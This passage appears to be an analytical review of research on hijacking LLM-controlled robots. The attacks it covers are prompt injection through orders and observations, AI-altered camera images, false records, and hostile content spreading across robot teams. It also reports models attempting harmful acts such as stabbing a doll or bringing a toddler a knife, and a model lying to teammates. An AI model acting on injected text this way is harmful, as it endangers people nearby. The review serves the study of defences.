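The success rate also depended on how the robot received its operator's orders. When the orders and the warning both came through the audio channel, the attack succeeded in 4.9 to 14 per cent of trials, averaged over all phrases and defences. When the orders came as typed text, the range was 2.2 to 3.9 per cent. Dorzhiev's robot used the riskier design, in which both came through a single channel.

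Labels separated the two less reliably. In one version, the transcript marked the operator as verified and the source of the warning as unknown. This reduced the attack's success on InternVL3.5 from 11.8 to 4.9 per cent, but Gemini and Qwen3-VL stopped slightly more often with the labels than without them.

An attacker can carry out the attack with a hidden loudspeaker, but the researchers acknowledge that someone who can hide one can often unplug the robot or block its path. An attacker who controls an online transcription service gains more from prompt injection, because that person could stop many robots without going near any of them.

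### Altered and blurred camera images

An attacker who controls a camera feed can change what the robot perceives without adding any words. Robocurve, which Y Combinator lists as a public benefit corporation for testing robots, tried this in its RoboSpoof experiment in November 2026.

According to the news site Arab48, which drew partly on a CNET report, the company tested two models from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google, all at their highest reasoning settings. Each controlled two robot arms using three low-resolution cameras. The five tasks were stabbing a doll that resembled a baby, putting a power strip in water, pouring water into a toaster, mixing two dangerous chemicals, and pouring a drink that was really bleach.

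The models did each task with unaltered images, with blurred ones, and with images that an AI system had altered to hide the danger. The AI-altered images showed the doll as an apple, the toaster as a cooking pot, and the chemicals with the labels of ordinary drinks. Each combination was run 12 times, for a total of 900 trials.

| Images | Trials in which the model attempted the task | Share |
|---|---|---|
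| True | 81 of 300 | 27% |
| Blurred | 263 of 300 | About 88% |
| Altered | 291 of 300 | 97% |

These counts come from ASCII.jp's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026), which points out that the researchers supplied the dangerous instructions as well as the images. In the doll task, they told the model to stab the object on the table, which is a reasonable request if the camera shows an apple.

The altered images therefore deceived the models without injecting an instruction. The scene the models received often contained nothing to refuse, so the 97 per cent figure doesn't mean that they abandoned their safety rules. Better training to refuse harmful requests would do little to prevent this deception. The attack also depends on somebody asking for the action. An attacker could make the request through the task interface or wait until an innocent user asks the robot to pour a drink.

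The blurred images are more troubling in one respect, because the models usually went ahead when a cautious planner could have asked for a clearer view before using the knife. Blurring removed information but added nothing false. *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* (Antipov, 2026) reports that even the most cautious of the five models was not fully protected against the visual tricks.

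False warnings can easily immobilise a robot that stops whenever it is unsure. But if the robot carries on when it can't identify an object, an attacker can easily use it for harm. Asking a person is often better than either, though an attacker can waste people's time by triggering too many questions.

The 27 per cent of attempts with true images needed no deception. In an earlier Robocurve test, RoboHarm, models attempted far more of the dangerous tasks without any tampering. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra together attempted the task in 158 of 160 trials, excluding a task with a doll. Fable refused the doll task all 20 times, while Astra never refused it. The two tests used partly different tasks and models, so neither shows how often robots in general accept dangerous requests.

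In RoboHarm, Astra completed 60 of the 97 tasks it attempted, and Fable completed 34 of 80. The RoboSpoof percentages count attempts rather than completed tasks, so they probably overstate how often the arms would have caused the damage.

Models can also misread a scene that nobody has tampered with. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) compared how Claude models handled everyday situations in text and while controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always acted safely in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. One, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these results don't estimate everyday risk. But they suggest that an attacker who tampers with the images is exploiting a weakness the models already have.

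Some image changes are more practical for an attacker than others. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* notes that real attackers rarely control every pixel and more often can alter only part of a physical object. Making a doll look like an apple on every camera requires access to the cameras, their connection or the software that handles the images. An attacker with that access may also be able to change the robot's orders, but a false image is still useful when the order has to come from an honest user.

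An attacker needs much less access to make other changes. A smear on the lens can blur a picture, though probably less evenly than the blur used in the test. An attacker could make bleach look like a drink by sticking a new label on the bottle, which might deceive a person as well as a robot.

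## The same injected text through both interfaces, for one robot and for a team

The attacks described so far used different robots, models and wordings, so we can't tell from their success rates whether a hostile sentence works better in an order or in what the robot perceives. Nagaraja and colleagues compared the two by putting the same sentences through both interfaces of one planner. They then used that planner to control two or three robots at once, and injected the text into only one robot's observations.

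### The kitchen experiment

The planner was LLaMAR, running on GPT-4o-mini because OpenAI had withdrawn the model LLaMAR originally used. Every run took place in the same simulated kitchen and lasted at most 30 steps. The released code leaves out the call that proposes corrections, so LLaMAR made three model calls at each step, to plan subtasks, act and check progress.

The researchers made 252 runs, usually five per condition, which is enough to reveal large effects but not to measure them precisely. Without an attack, a single robot put all the food in the fridge in 7 of 10 runs, put a plate, a mug and a bowl in the fridge in 4 of 10, and sliced four foods in 2 of 10. A separate program scored the runs from the simulator's records, so a planner that wrongly marked a job as finished couldn't distort the results.

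The researchers added the same hostile text either to the end of the order or to the list of observations. They used five kinds of wording:

- a bare order, with no reason given
- claimed authority, in which the order poses as an override from above
- false context, in which an invented safety notice supplies a reason for the act
- task corruption, in which a false fault report redirects the robot's own job
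- a command-like format, which imitates the simulator's commands

Except in task corruption, where the goal was to get the food put in the bin, the attacker had one of two goals. The simple one was to break a mug and an egg, two acts that don't depend on each other. The other was to pick up a knife, open the microwave, put the knife inside and close the door, where each act depends on the ones before it.

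The attack success rate in this study is the share of the actions the attacker wanted that the robot completed, averaged over the runs. A robot that breaks the mug but never finds the egg scores 0.5, and one that picks up the knife and does nothing more with it scores 0.25.

### Orders and observations compared

| Wording | Simple goal, task interface | Simple goal, perception interface | Chain, task interface | Chain, perception interface |
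|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare order | 0.50 | 0.20 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claimed authority | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| False context | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Command-like format | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Task corruption (own goal) | 0.00 | 0.20 | Not tested | Not tested |

For the simple goal, claimed authority, false context and command-like format worked about equally well through either interface. Each condition involved ten objects, two in each of five runs, so a gap of 0.10 is one more broken object. But the robot acted on the bare order in four of five runs when the order was in the task field, and in only one of five when it was among the observations. GPT-4o-mini apparently gives the task field some extra weight, but a little persuasion is enough to offset this when the order is among the observations.

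Nagaraja and colleagues write that the gap between interfaces was at most 0.10 for every wording except the bare order, but in their figures the gap for task corruption is 0.20. It comes from a single run in which the robot put food in the bin, so it is weak evidence that the interfaces differ.

The success rate also doesn't reflect how the false fault report stopped deliveries. Through both interfaces, the robot delivered no food to the fridge in any of the ten runs, compared with 77 per cent of the items when nobody attacked it. The wording combined a false fact (the fridge is faulty) with an order (use the bin), and the robot seems to have accepted the fact but nearly always failed to carry out the order. The researchers say that the model ignored this wording in the task field, because the robot never tried the bin, but a robot that had ignored the text would have kept filling the fridge.

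The wordings also differed in how quickly they took effect. When the text claimed authority, the model turned to the attacker's objects at step 0 or 1 through either interface and abandoned the fridge job. It usually broke only one object because, according to the researchers, it hadn't explored enough of the kitchen to find the other. False context among the observations took effect later, at a median of step 11. By then the robot had seen more of the room, and after breaking things it always went back to its own job. The false context therefore did more of what the attacker wanted and disrupted the robot's job less.

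### Why the longer attack needed the task interface

The two interfaces differed much more clearly on the chain of four acts. Averaged over the three wordings tested on both goals, success through the observations fell from 0.63 for the simple goal to 0.15 for the chain. Success on the chain through the task interface was still between 0.35 and 0.60.

The score gives credit for single steps, so even 0.15 overstates how often the attack fully succeeded. With text among the observations, the robot completed nine of 60 possible steps over 15 runs. Three of these steps came from the runs with false context and one from the runs with the command-like format, so none of those ten runs can have completed the four-step chain. The other five runs completed five steps in total, so at most one can have ended with the knife in a closed microwave. By the same arithmetic, at most six of the 15 runs through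 the task interface can have ended that way.

Nagaraja and colleagues say the difference arises because every module reads the task field, so the planning call turns the hostile order into subtasks, the acting call follows them and the checking call tracks them. They say text among the observations reaches only the acting call. The planning call keeps writing legitimate subtasks, and the robot can't keep up a long sequence of actions that isn't in its plan.

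The planning call probably does receive the text. Morrison Orozco and colleagues designed LLaMAR so that every module receives all the robots' observations unless stated otherwise, and the newer study's diagram shows the planning call reading them too. In a later experiment with two robots, the planning call read the hostile text among one robot's observations and wrote the attacker's goal into the subtask list in three of five runs. Perhaps it reads the text in both cases but treats the task field as the job to divide up and the observations as circumstances to take into account. The subtask lists from the chain runs would help test this explanation, but the researchers discuss such lists only for the later experiment.

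The robot may also have run out of time. When the injected text was among the observations, the robot first turned to the knife or the microwave at a median of step 20 for false context and step 17 for command-like text. That left few of the run's 30 steps for the chain's four dependent actions. When the text came through the task interface, the robot turned to them immediately. But lack of time can't be the whole explanation, because the robot reacted at step 1 to text claiming authority among the observations and still completed only a quarter of the chain.

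The command-like format had the largest gap, scoring 0.60 when given to a module that was writing a plan and 0.05 when it appeared as an item in a list of objects in view. Its text already lists the four acts in the right order, which is useful for writing a plan.

### Finishing the robot's job and the attacker's

The researchers sorted the 80 attacked runs of the fridge task into four outcomes.

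| Outcome | Simple goal and task corruption | Chain | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's acts done, robot's task failed | 27 | 17 | 44 (55%) |
| Attacker's acts done, robot's task completed | 8 | 2 | 10 (12.5%) |
| Only the robot's task completed | 4 | 2 | 6 (7.5%) |
| Neither | 11 | 9 | 20 (25%) |

The first two rows must include attacks that only partly succeeded. They contain 19 chain runs, but based on the chain's scores, at most seven of those attacks could have fully succeeded. The attack also did not cause every failed task, since the robot completed its task only 70 per cent of the time without one. Under attack, it completed its task in 16 of the 80 runs, or 20 per cent.

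In the ten runs where the robot did both jobs, the food was in the fridge at the end, so an operator who checked only for that would have found nothing wrong. To notice the attack, the operator would have to look for actions that the task didn't call for, such as breaking a mug.

If injected text makes a robot destroy an object its task requires, the robot can't finish the task even if it later returns to it. Nagaraja and colleagues tested two kinds of injected text, claimed authority and false context, on a robot told to put a plate, a mug and a bowl in the fridge. The robot broke the mug in 19 of 20 runs, always before trying to put it away. In all five runs with false context placed among the observations, it then delivered the plate and the bowl.

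On the slicing task, the same two wordings scored 0.80 to 0.90, up from 0.50 to 0.70 on the original fridge task. The researchers attribute this to the robot's route, since slicing four foods takes it past more of the kitchen, including the egg. Their counts support this explanation. In the crockery runs, the robot broke the mug 19 times but the egg only once. In the slicing runs, where it had to find the egg anyway, it broke the egg 19 times and the mug 16 times. A robot's exposure to an attack therefore depends partly on where its task takes it, even if the model and the hostile text stay the same.

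The simulator allows a robot to slice an egg that is already broken. With false context among the observations, the robot "completed" the slicing task in 4 of 5 runs, compared with 2 of 10 without an attack. Judged by task completion alone, the attack would seem to have helped.

### One model in charge of two robots

When LLaMAR controls a team, a single acting call receives every robot's observations and returns an action for each robot. The prompt always lists the robots in the order Alice, Bob, Charlie. For the team experiments, the researchers used the false-context wording, the simple goal and the original fridge task.

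| Where the text was | Attack success rate | Alice acted wrongly | Bob acted wrongly | Team finished its task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | – | 0% | 0% | 2 of 5 |
| Alice's observations | 0.80 | Not counted | 100% | 3 of 5 |
| Bob's observations | 0.80 | 0% | Not counted | 0 of 5 |
| Both robots' observations | 1.00 | 50% | 100% | 3 of 5 |
| The shared order | 0.90 | 50% | 100% | 1 of 5 |

The percentages for acting wrongly are the share of runs in which a robot took at least one hostile action. Two of them are given as 50 per cent, which is impossible with five runs. Injected text in Alice's observations led Bob to act wrongly every time, although Bob's own observations contained nothing hostile. Injected text in Bob's observations never affected Alice.

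In the runs where only Alice received the text, Bob did most of the damage, averaging 2.0 hostile actions per run to Alice's 0.6. The model read the notice in Alice's observations, assigned the breaking to Bob and kept Alice on the fridge job. This makes the attack harder to investigate, because whoever looks into the broken mug will start with Bob, whose camera never captured the notice.

A team can also do both its own task and the attacker's more easily than a single robot can. In the 30 attacked team runs, including those with three robots, the team completed its task and at least part of the attacker's goal 13 times. With the same wording and goal, a single robot did so in at most 2 of 10 runs.

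### Does the order of the prompt explain it?

Nagaraja and colleagues attribute the one-way spread to the order of the prompt. Alice's observations come first, so the model has read any text in them by the time it chooses Bob's action. They argue that when the text is in Bob's observations, the model chooses Alice's action before reading the text.

This argument doesn't fit how language models work. A model receives its whole prompt before it writes the first word, so in a shared call Bob's observations are available when it chooses for Alice. Order can still influence a model, but it must do so some other way.

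Alternatively, the model may tend to give any extra job to Bob. Bob did most of the breaking regardless of which robot received the text. When only Bob received it, Bob took 6.6 hostile actions per run and Alice took none. When both received it, Bob took 7.2 and Alice took 2.4. Alice did most of the ordinary work, with 22 to 24 task actions per run compared with about 12 for Bob when only one of them had received the text. The model may have treated Alice as the main worker because that name comes first, or because of where the robots stood in the kitchen. The researchers could have tested these two explanations by swapping the names in the prompt while leaving the robots where they were.

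The results with three robots are consistent with both explanations. Injected text in Alice's observations led Bob to act wrongly in three of five runs, and Charlie in three of five. Injected text in Charlie's observations affected neither Alice nor Bob. Nobody tested injecting text into the observations of Bob, the middle robot.

With the injected text in Charlie's observations, the team finished its task in 4 of 5 runs, compared with 2 of 5 without an attack. The researchers suggest that Alice and Bob sensed a failing teammate and worked harder to compensate. But one model chose the actions of all three, so a simpler explanation is that it moved work away from Charlie. The difference of two runs may also well be due to chance.

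They also recommend listing the robots that handle untrusted input after the other robots in the prompt. This takes no extra work, but it would be unwise to rely on it until somebody has tested the effect of the order separately.

### A separate call for each robot

If injected text spreads through the shared call, giving each robot its own call should stop it. Nagaraja and colleagues changed LLaMAR so that the acting call ran once per robot, with only that robot's observations and state in the prompt. The robots still shared the task, the subtask list, the memory, and the planning and checking calls.

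They first repeated the shared-call condition with the text in Alice's observations. Bob acted wrongly in 60 per cent of runs, down from 100 per cent the first time, which suggests how much results can vary with five runs per condition. With separate calls, the figure fell to 0 per cent.

Bob acted wrongly in 8 of 10 runs across the two shared-call groups, compared with 0 of 5 with separate calls. In a three-robot team with separate calls, neither Bob nor Charlie acted wrongly in any of five runs. Together, these results are stronger evidence than the fall from three runs to none, which would be weak by itself. With separate calls, the hostile notice is also no longer among the observations the model reads when it chooses for Bob, so there is good reason to expect the effect.

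Hostile content still reached Bob's call in the three runs mentioned earlier, because the planning call had put the attacker's goal in the subtask list that both robots share. The model ignored that goal when choosing for Bob. The researchers think it did so because the task field still contained the original order. That order protected a robot much less when the notice was in the robot's own observations.

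Separate calls protect a robot's teammates, but not the robot that receives the text. With nobody to hand the job to, Alice's hostile actions rose from 0.8 to 4.4 per run. The team's attack success rate fell from 0.90 to 0.50. When both robots had the text in their observations, Bob acted wrongly in every run despite the separate calls. Hostile content could also still spread through the shared memory, and in one of five further runs it led Bob to a wrong action.

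### Robots that send each other messages

A designer could go further and give every robot its own planner and memory. The robots would then have to coordinate by sending messages, which can carry hostile content.

In *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested simulated teams of robots, each with its own language model. The robots patrolled a warehouse, worked in a hospital or escorted a dangerous load. The attacker could talk to only one robot. The attack is direct injection in stages, with retries allowed. The attacker first gets that robot to pass content on to its teammates.

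The researchers recorded 832 unsafe events. They traced 38.5 per cent directly to the robot that the attacker had talked to, and 61.5 per cent to messages that other robots had forwarded. In 44.2 per cent of the events, the content had passed through at least three hops, and in 10.3 per cent at least five.

A model that behaves well when a stranger addresses it can still spread an attack. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, scored 100 out of 100 on a test of how well a single robot resists forbidden requests. In the warehouse, its team nevertheless scored 0.62 for infectiousness, a scale from 0 to 1 for how much of the possible unsafe behaviour appears in the other robots. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a far older model, scored 0.69. (The study's "obedience" score, which reached 1.00, is easier to misread. It counts only the messages that the first robot had already accepted, so it doesn't mean that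 the robot never refused.)

The researchers attribute this to a change in how robots treat content as it passes between them. A robot may refuse a stranger's request but accept the same claim in a progress report from another robot. LLaMAR's separate calls suggest a similar effect on a smaller scale, since hostile content got furthest when it was in the memory that the team itself had written.

### Which kind of team is most exposed

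In *When Coordination Becomes a Threat*, the same group (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) then compared three ways of organising a team. They tested attacks by an outsider who talks to one robot and by an insider who already controls one, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen3. This table gives the acceptance rates for the outsider, against robots with safety rules in their prompts.

| Organisation | First robot or its team accepts the outside claim | Average score for unsafe actions |
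|---|---|---|
| Robots message one another freely | 92.9% | 0.895 |
| A central planner writes a first plan, then the robots message one another | 45.5% | About 0.61 |
| A central planner collects the robots' reports and assigns the work | 30.4% | 0.344 |

The last column averages over both attackers, with and without the safety rules. It gives extra weight to claims that travelled further, and it can exceed 1, so it is not a success rate.

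Huang and colleagues conclude that free messaging is the most exposed design and that a central planner that handles all reports is the least exposed. The second conclusion is better supported. Teams with free messaging did three tasks that teams with the other designs did not attempt, so their high score may partly reflect the tasks. Teams with the two central-planner designs did the same two tasks, so comparing their scores of 0.61 and 0.34 is fairer.

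They left out teams in which one central model chooses every robot's actions, reasoning that the robots in such a team don't talk to one another and so provide no natural path for an attack. But LLaMAR is organised this way, and hostile text still passed from Alice to Bob without a message between them, because both robots' observations were in the same prompt.

Insiders, who have more access, usually did more harm than outsiders. When the prompts contained safety rules, insiders scored 0.618 on average and outsiders 0.484. But in a patrol by ground robots and drones under the design that begins with a central plan, an outsider scored 0.69 against GPT-4o, while an insider caused no unsafe actions. The scores aren't perfectly comparable, because the outsider's score includes the first robot's actions, while the insider's leaves out those of the robot the attacker controls.

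The researchers also tried labelling unverified messages so that robots wouldn't treat them as established fact. In a small test on Qwen3, this cut the share of attacks that led to a violation from 70.0 to 36.6 per cent.

### False reports and the cost of checking them

Some false claims disrupt a team without persuading any robot to do something dangerous. In *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems*, Khalid and Min (2026) simulated a warehouse with 3 to 12 robots and assumed that the central language model had already accepted an attacker's false report of obstacles. The route planner then sent robots around empty floor. Each detour took up space that other robots had planned to use, so robots whose routes had never crossed the supposed obstacles also changed course.

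Their remedy is to send a few robots to look. Robots whose routes the report threatens make a provisional detour if they can't wait for the answer, and the others carry on as before. They measured the benefit as

`C = 1 − D_method / D_believe`

where D_method is the extra distance the fleet travels under the remedy and D_believe is the extra distance if it simply believes the report. A value of 1 means that the false report caused no extra travel, and a negative value means that checking cost more than being fooled. The remedy scored between 0.60 and 1.00 in 11 of 12 conditions. The exception was a team of three whose routes all crossed the supposed obstacle, where it scored −0.65 because so small a team couldn't spare a robot to go and look.

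The three cruder methods of checking, which inspected every reported obstacle regardless of whether it affected the work, did far worse, scoring below zero in all 12 conditions. An attacker who only wants to waste a fleet's time can therefore succeed even if the fleet never accepts the false report as true. However, every obstacle in these tests was imaginary, so they don't measure the harm of doubting a true report.

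*Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026) also tests checks, in this case on a drone swarm. A language model decides which ground sensors the swarm should visit, and an attacker falsifies the sensors' reports to redirect it. Five layers of checks kept the attacker from controlling the schedule but raised the cumulative cost by 74 or 79 per cent, depending on the detector.

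Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Lie Rarely, Lie Big*, worked out how much protection a given amount of checking provides. In their simulation, four robots survey a grid and pool their measurements, but one of them lies. This attacker is an insider who knows how the team detects lies, so it is far from black-box. A neighbour can measure a place again, but that uses up effort it could have spent on the survey. If neighbours choose at random which reports to check, the chance *q* that one of them checks a given report is at least

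`q ≥ 1 − Π_j (1 − 1/E_j)^(s_j)`

Here s_j is the number of checks that neighbour *j* makes while the report is still unconfirmed, and E_j is the largest number of reports it chooses from. Π_j is the product over all neighbours. If three neighbours each make two checks among ten reports, *q* is at least 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 per cent.

They then calculated the most damage a liar can do while causing only a limited number of extra alarms. When *q* is below about 0.89, the worst case is a few very large lies. Above that, it is many errors small enough to pass for noise. All the teams they attacked had a *q* below that level, where more checking helps a great deal. By their approximate bound, raising *q* from 0.35 to 0.70 cuts the possible damage from lies about places that nobody else has measured to less than a quarter of its previous value.

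Robots running on Qwen3-8B checked more reports than a scripted team did. In runs without an attacker, they re-measured 72 per cent of the least-connected robot's reports, compared with 35 per cent for the scripted team, although their prompt didn't specify how much to check. The same scripted liar did 31 to 68 per cent less damage to them than to the scripted team. However, how much they checked was hard to predict. In teams of six, they checked more of a robot's reports when it had more neighbours, but fewer again when it had four.

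Anand and Pappas found that a language model was bad at hiding its deception. They told it how the alarms worked and how many it could risk setting off, and it set off about ten more than an honest robot would, whatever the limit. They conclude that a defender who counted alarms would catch it within a single run.

All of this assumes that a second robot can check a claim by looking. Liu and colleagues, who describe research on attacks between robots as sparse, argue that a robot should also check who made the claim and whether that robot had the authority to make it. These checks matter most when another measurement can't settle the question. For example, a robot can drive to an aisle and see that it is clear, but it can't use its camera to determine whether an egg is safe to eat.

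## When a changed plan becomes a wrong action

When injected text changes a robot's plan, the new plan is still only text. The robot can carry it out only if the objects in the plan exist and are within reach. They must also be in a state that allows the action. For example, the robot can't put a knife in a microwave while the door is shut. The robot then has to execute the skill, which for a real arm means closing the gripper in the right place.

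Plans often fail at these points even without an attacker. *Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning* (2026) describes simulated robots told to put a tomato in the fridge and turn off the light. The first plan failed after the tomato was picked up, because no step opened the fridge. The second plan had another robot open it but still failed. The third plan also moved a robot out of the way, and it worked. An attacker who wanted the tomato in the fridge would have needed the same corrections.

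How often plans fail depends heavily on the model. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) compared planning methods in AI2-THOR, the simulator used for the kitchen tests. In one scene, the SMART-LLM method produced a plan in every run with either model tested, but execution succeeded in only 10 per cent of runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 80 per cent with GPT-5.

Controlling an arm lowers the success rate further. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 42 simulated tasks. When the model could move objects directly, without the arm, it succeeded in 76.2 per cent of episodes. With the arm and a standard control interface, it succeeded in 22.5 per cent. It often failed because the arm missed a grasp by a few millimetres or dropped the object. With control software that previews each movement and lets the model recover from mistakes, it succeeded in 59.2 per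 cent, although the model also had a higher reasoning setting in that test.

Nobody attacked these robots, but the skill that lets a robot recover after dropping a tomato also lets it recover after dropping a knife during a harmful task. Any protection that clumsiness gives against injected text will therefore probably shrink as robots improve.

### False records of objects and places

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how many hijacked plans end in the result the attacker wanted in *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*. Their attack falsifies the written records that describe the robot's surroundings to the planner, without changing the user's instruction. These records cover objects, their properties and locations, what the robot can do with them, the stage of the task, and whether the last action worked. In one test, a robot told to pick up bread picked up a tomato instead.

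The attacker can't add an order or invent an object, and may change only records relevant to a goal chosen in advance. If the attacker changes several records, those records must agree with each other. For example, a changed record could place an object on the wrong table, as long as no other record gave a different location.

Liu and colleagues assume the attacker can write to these records but don't explain how the attacker would gain that access. They mention manipulated perception, corrupted maps and faulty feedback as possible causes of false records, but test none of them. Their success rates therefore measure what happens once the records are false, not how easily an outsider could falsify them.

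The researchers report two rates. Planning success is the share of trials in which the robot adopts the attacker's goal in its plan, and execution success is the share in which that goal has been achieved in the final state. Both rates count only trials in which the robot completed the user's task when nobody attacked it. The researchers also removed goals the robot couldn't have achieved in the scene.

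They used three set-ups: ProgPrompt, which writes plans as programs for a simulated household; VoxPoser, which controls a simulated arm; and a household robot in AI2-THOR.

| Set-up | Model | User's task completed, no attack | Planning success | Execution success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgPrompt | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.3% | 100% | 47.1% |
| ProgPrompt | GPT-5.6-luna | 36.7% | 98.2% | 63.6% |
| ProgPrompt | Qwen-3.6-Plus | 30% | 91.1% | 44.4% |
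| VoxPoser | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25.3% | 97.4% | 42.1% |
| VoxPoser | GPT-5.6-luna | 38.7% | 91.4% | 41.4% |
| VoxPoser | Qwen-3.6-Plus | 41.3% | 100% | 48.4% |
| AI2-THOR | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.3% | 100% | 48.1% |
| AI2-THOR | GPT-5.6-luna | 70% | 47.6% | 34.3% |
| AI2-THOR | Qwen-3.6-Plus | 68.7% | 100% | 50.5% |

The planner adopted the attacker's goal more than 90 per cent of the time in eight of the nine combinations, but the robot achieved it only 34 to 64 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to missing or infeasible steps, objects out of reach and unmet preconditions.

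Much of the gap between changing a robot's plan and achieving the attacker's goal may be due to the robot's ordinary incompetence. These robots completed only 25 to 70 per cent of their users' tasks, and they can fail at an attacker's task in the same way. The researchers could have tested this by giving the robot the attacker's goal as an ordinary user instruction and counting how often it succeeded.

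When the same goals were put into the records as plain orders, GPT-5.6-luna and Qwen-3.6-Plus adopted them in only about 6 per cent of AI2-THOR trials, compared with 47.6 and 100 per cent when the attack used false facts. So a model that usually ignores orders among its observations can still be misled by false facts there. The difference was not always this large. DeepSeek-V4-Pro adopted 88.5 per cent of the ordered goals in AI2-THOR, and in the other set-ups the three models adopted between 29 and 87 per cent.

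The comparison may also be somewhat biased against the orders. With DeepSeek in ProgPrompt, harmless text in the style of an injected order cut the robot's success at its own task from 45.3 to 18 per cent, while harmless text in the style of a record left it at 46 per cent. Some of the plain orders may have failed because text in that style disrupts the planner regardless of its content.

#### What made the false records work

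The researchers then removed parts of the attack one at a time. The results for the full attack match those for DeepSeek in AI2-THOR.

| Version of the attack | Planning success | Execution success |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 100% | 48.1% |
| No last-minute check of objects and preconditions | 98.1% | 44.2% |
| Changed records need not agree | 37.5% | 25% |
| False claims not matched to the right kind of record | 12.5% | 6.7% |

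A false claim in the wrong kind of record was far less effective than a plain order. The assumption that the attacker has write access is therefore important, because someone holding up a sign can't normally choose which record the robot's software will put the words in. The attacker in this study needs to know how the records are organised and may have to change several at once.

Matching and agreement helped persuade the planner, but there is no sign that they helped the robot carry out the plan. With the full attack, there were 48 per cent as many execution successes as planning successes. The figure was about 54 per cent without matching and 67 per cent without agreement. The last-minute check probably mattered little because the researchers had already removed infeasible goals.

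Liu and colleagues also tried the attack on a real humanoid robot with orders to follow a route once and return to its starting point. Given false records, the robot left the route midway and walked towards a computer, which shows that false text can make a robot physically leave its route. But the robot didn't send camera images to the planner, so the researchers typed in the description of the room. They also give no success rate.

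### Why the kitchen tests had almost no gap

In the kitchen tests, Nagaraja and colleagues found that the share of hostile acts the robot attempted was on average 2 percentage points higher than the share it completed. They conclude that the steps between the model's output and the robot's action gave almost no accidental protection. The false-records study found gaps of 13 to 52 percentage points in the same simulator, AI2-THOR, so the difference between the studies can't be due to the simulator.

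The two studies start counting at different points. The kitchen study counted an attempt when the model ordered a particular act, such as breaking the egg. If the robot turned to the attacker's goal but never found the egg, breaking it counted as neither attempted nor done. Liu and colleagues would count a plan to break both objects as a planning success and the unbroken egg as an execution failure.

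The kitchen figures also don't count failed tries when a later try succeeds. If a robot fails twice to break a mug and succeeds on the third try, its checklist shows one attempted act and one completed act. Breaking an object within reach also takes less preparation than moving the right object to the right place.

The 0.02 gap came from a single run in which the model tried to have food put in the bin, but the action failed in the simulator because a precondition was not met. The kitchen result therefore means that the robot usually completed hostile acts once the model ordered them, not that most hijacked plans succeed, as the four-step attack with the knife showed.

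### Commercial robots that moved unasked

Sometimes a robot performs an action that wasn't in the plan. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion*, looked for such cases on four commercial robots: the AgiBot X2, Booster K1, Unitree G1 and Unitree Go2. A program tried remarks that didn't explicitly ask for any action and recorded what the robots did across 133,400 executions.

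In one case, a user asked the G1 for code containing a name that matched one of the robot's built-in motions. The language model correctly treated this as a programming question and wrote the code. The software that turns the model's output into commands found the name in the text, and the robot threw a punch.

Such translation errors were a small minority. Huang and colleagues classified 1,388 mismatches between what the user meant and what the robot did:

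- In 1,240 cases, the language model added a goal that the user had not expressed, for example by treating the mention of a street as a wish to go there.
- In 78 cases, the model understood the user but the downstream software misread its output.
- In 70 cases, the model mistook a remark for a request.

In about 94 per cent of the mismatches, the robot's motion roughly matched its plan, but the plan was wrong. Comparing the motion with the plan would therefore catch few of these mismatches.

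No hostile order was needed to make the robots move, but the program searched for remarks that would do so, as an attacker might. The counts therefore don't measure how often a robot would move unasked in normal use.

Many commands also failed on the real G1 because the robot was in the wrong physical state, for instance sitting down when the command was to walk. This happened to 855 of the 1,783 commands that the remarks triggered (48 per cent). The rate is probably higher for a search that triggers unrelated commands than for a planner working through one task.

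### How to read an attack success rate

For injected text to produce the result the attacker wants, three things normally have to happen. The text has to reach the prompt in readable form (*R*), the plan has to adopt the attacker's goal (*A*), and the robot has to achieve it (*E*). The probability of all three is

`P(R, A, E) = P(R) · P(A | R) · P(E | R, A)`

Each study measures only part of this product, and some define the goal so loosely that almost any failure counts.

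| Test | How the text reached the model | What acted | What counted as success | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False records | Inserted directly | Simulated robots | Attacker's goal holds at the end | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.6-luna, Qwen-3.6-Plus |
| Kitchen robot | Inserted directly | Simulated robot | Share of hostile acts completed | GPT-4o-mini |
| *PINA*, indoor agent | Inserted directly | Simulated agent | A large loss of path efficiency | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |
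| False spoken warnings | Inserted as a transcript | Nothing | Model chooses to stop | GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 |
| Sorting table | Photograph of a printed note | Nothing | Plan names the attacker's item and basket | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-VL-32B |
| *CHAI*, small vehicle | Camera image of a printed sign | Nothing | Model orders the vehicle forward | GPT-4o, InternVL2.5 |

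When researchers insert the text directly into the model's input, they set P(R) to 1. The rates they measure apply to an attacker who controls a task queue, but are too high for one who relies on a camera to read a sign from across a room. Tests that use photographs of real notes include the reading step, at least for the views the researchers chose.

A test on single images, such as that of Samarakoon and colleagues, stops at the plan, so its rates don't account for missed grasps or anything else that happens as the robot moves. A later view may let the robot correct the mistake, or give the attacker another chance. The rooftop sign in *CHAI* worked more often in simulated flight than on single images, so we can't assume that a closed loop always lowers the rate.

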